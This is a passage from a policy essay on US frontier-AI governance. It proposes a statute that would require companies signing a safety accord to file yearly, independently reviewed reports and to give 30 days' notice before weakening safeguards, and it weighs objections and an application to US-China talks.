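Trump's White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard", so it may well resist a federal floor that leaves stricter state laws in place. The accord could be a compromise, because Trump has signed its four steps and accepted that Congress might write them into law. OpenAI supports mandatory outside audits too, though it hasn't endorsed the whole FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

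A law that both parties accepted would be hard to repeal but might be easier to weaken, since Maltzman and Shipan found that Congress is more likely to amend major laws passed under divided government.

The new committee chairs won't need a law to call the six companies to a hearing in February and ask whether each met its January deadlines. But whoever controls the committee decides whether to hold a hearing, and the next majority might not.

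### One statute for the accord

Congress could instead require reports on the promises that the companies have already made. A short statute might contain these clauses:

1. Each company that signed the accord must publish a report every 31 January and send it to Congress. The duty passes to anyone who takes over its frontier models.
2. The report must state what the company promised, what it did that year, and what it changed, with the old wording beside the new. The chief executive must sign it.
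3. An independent reviewer must check the report against the company's records and the previous year's promises, and publish the findings.
4. The company must give the public 30 days' notice before it drops or weakens a promised safeguard, or leaves the accord. In an emergency it may act immediately, but must explain itself within 72 hours.
5. A new chief executive or owner must publish a signed statement within 60 days saying which promises the company still keeps.
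6. Members of the public may ask a court to order the release of a missing report.
7. These duties last until Congress repeals them.

The first clause would settle who owes the report. The White House's December list already names SpaceX in place of xAI, which was in the September accord, and people shouldn't have to work out from a press release which company is responsible. A fixed date would let outsiders notice a missing report, and the right to sue would let them act on it. The fifth clause would have applied at Nvidia if Huang had stayed away longer.

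The fourth clause makes the largest change to SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, both of which let a company act first and explain later. It also avoids the weakness of the Iran certification, because the existing safeguard stays in place unless somebody openly moves to end it. The company has to wait while employees, customers and legislators make their case, but it doesn't need Congress's permission.

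The earlier example of a chief executive who wants to end outside testing gives a rough idea of the effect. Under SB 53, rewriting the framework had an expected cost of $27 million, so a saving of $40 million was enough to end the tests. Suppose that advance notice makes a rewrite anger people four-fifths as much as an open breach, instead of half as much, because they can object while there is still time to change the decision. An open breach costs $60 million in that example, and there is a 90% chance that people notice the notice. The cost of rewriting becomes

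$$0.9\times(0.8\times\$60\text{ million})=\$43.2\text{ million}.$$

The chief executive now keeps the tests, because skipping them secretly would be even worse with a reviewer watching. These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the assumption about anger. If nobody objects during the 30 days, the notice adds very little.

The statute also couldn't make a vague promise precise. A reviewer can easily check whether a company hired an auditor, but will struggle to judge whether its controls are "robust". The report should therefore cover the accord's specific commitments and the internal standards that the companies have promised to set by 31 January.

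### The objections

The technology changes so quickly that a safeguard that made sense in January may be useless by June. A month's notice could delay an improvement or keep engineers busy with a test that no longer finds anything. The FRONTIER Act has officials review its minimum requirements every year to help them keep pace. The illustrative statute could let a company replace a safeguard immediately if the reviewer agreed in writing that the new one was at least as strong. That would give the reviewer considerable power, and companies would have an incentive to look for a lenient one.

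Notice of a dropped safeguard could also show attackers where a company's defences had weakened. Companies would need to black out some details, as the FRONTIER Act allows, while giving the reviewer the full text. But companies and governments also have less respectable reasons for secrecy. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that in August 2026 the federal government was keeping its rulebook for frontier AI private, which annoyed smaller laboratories. Companies can't easily prepare for rules they aren't allowed to read, and voters can't tell whether a new administration has relaxed them.

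Smaller firms would struggle more than Google to pay for lawyers and auditors. The FRONTIER Act limits most of its duties to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million, so few start-ups would be affected. A law limited to the accord's six signatories would cost smaller firms nothing. But it would punish companies for signing, because a rival that had promised nothing would have nothing to report, and the six might promise less next time. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring every developer above a high spending threshold to state publicly each year whether it had made the same promises, while leaving it free to answer no.

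The companies that will have to follow these rules are also helping to write them. Anthropic has drafted a bill, and OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Under the accord, the signatories will meet regularly to set common standards. They know the technology better than most legislators do, but they might choose standards that they already meet and newcomers don't. The Cato Institute complains that smaller companies had no say when the largest ones agreed to rules that may eventually govern everyone.

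A duty to report on each company's own promises is less open to this kind of influence than a detailed technical standard, because it doesn't force one company to copy another's methods. The choice of reviewer is more vulnerable to it. The FRONTIER Act forbids auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, bans payment that depends on the results, and requires the Government Accountability Office to report annually on the independence of the firms that assess the very largest developers. The illustrative statute would need similar rules.

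### An American promise to China

The same duty could make an American promise in the AI talks with China slightly more believable. Suppose a president told Beijing that American developers would have outsiders test their most dangerous models. Chinese officials could read the companies' yearly reports, and would get a month's warning if a company planned to stop the outside testing. At present they would have to rely on the president's word, press reports and their own spies.

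Congress would probably learn the text of such an understanding under the amended Case–Zablocki Act, but not whether the United States was keeping its side. Congress could require a yearly report on U.S. compliance. It could also require thirty days' notice before an administration abandons the promise, as it did for the sanctions on Russia.

This requirement would not make China keep its promises, and a future president could still leave after the thirty days. The notice might even make leaving more attractive, because a president whose supporters distrust China could please them by announcing a withdrawal. A promise to share information about accidents would be more likely to last than a promise to slow down development, since both countries would lose something if the warnings stopped.
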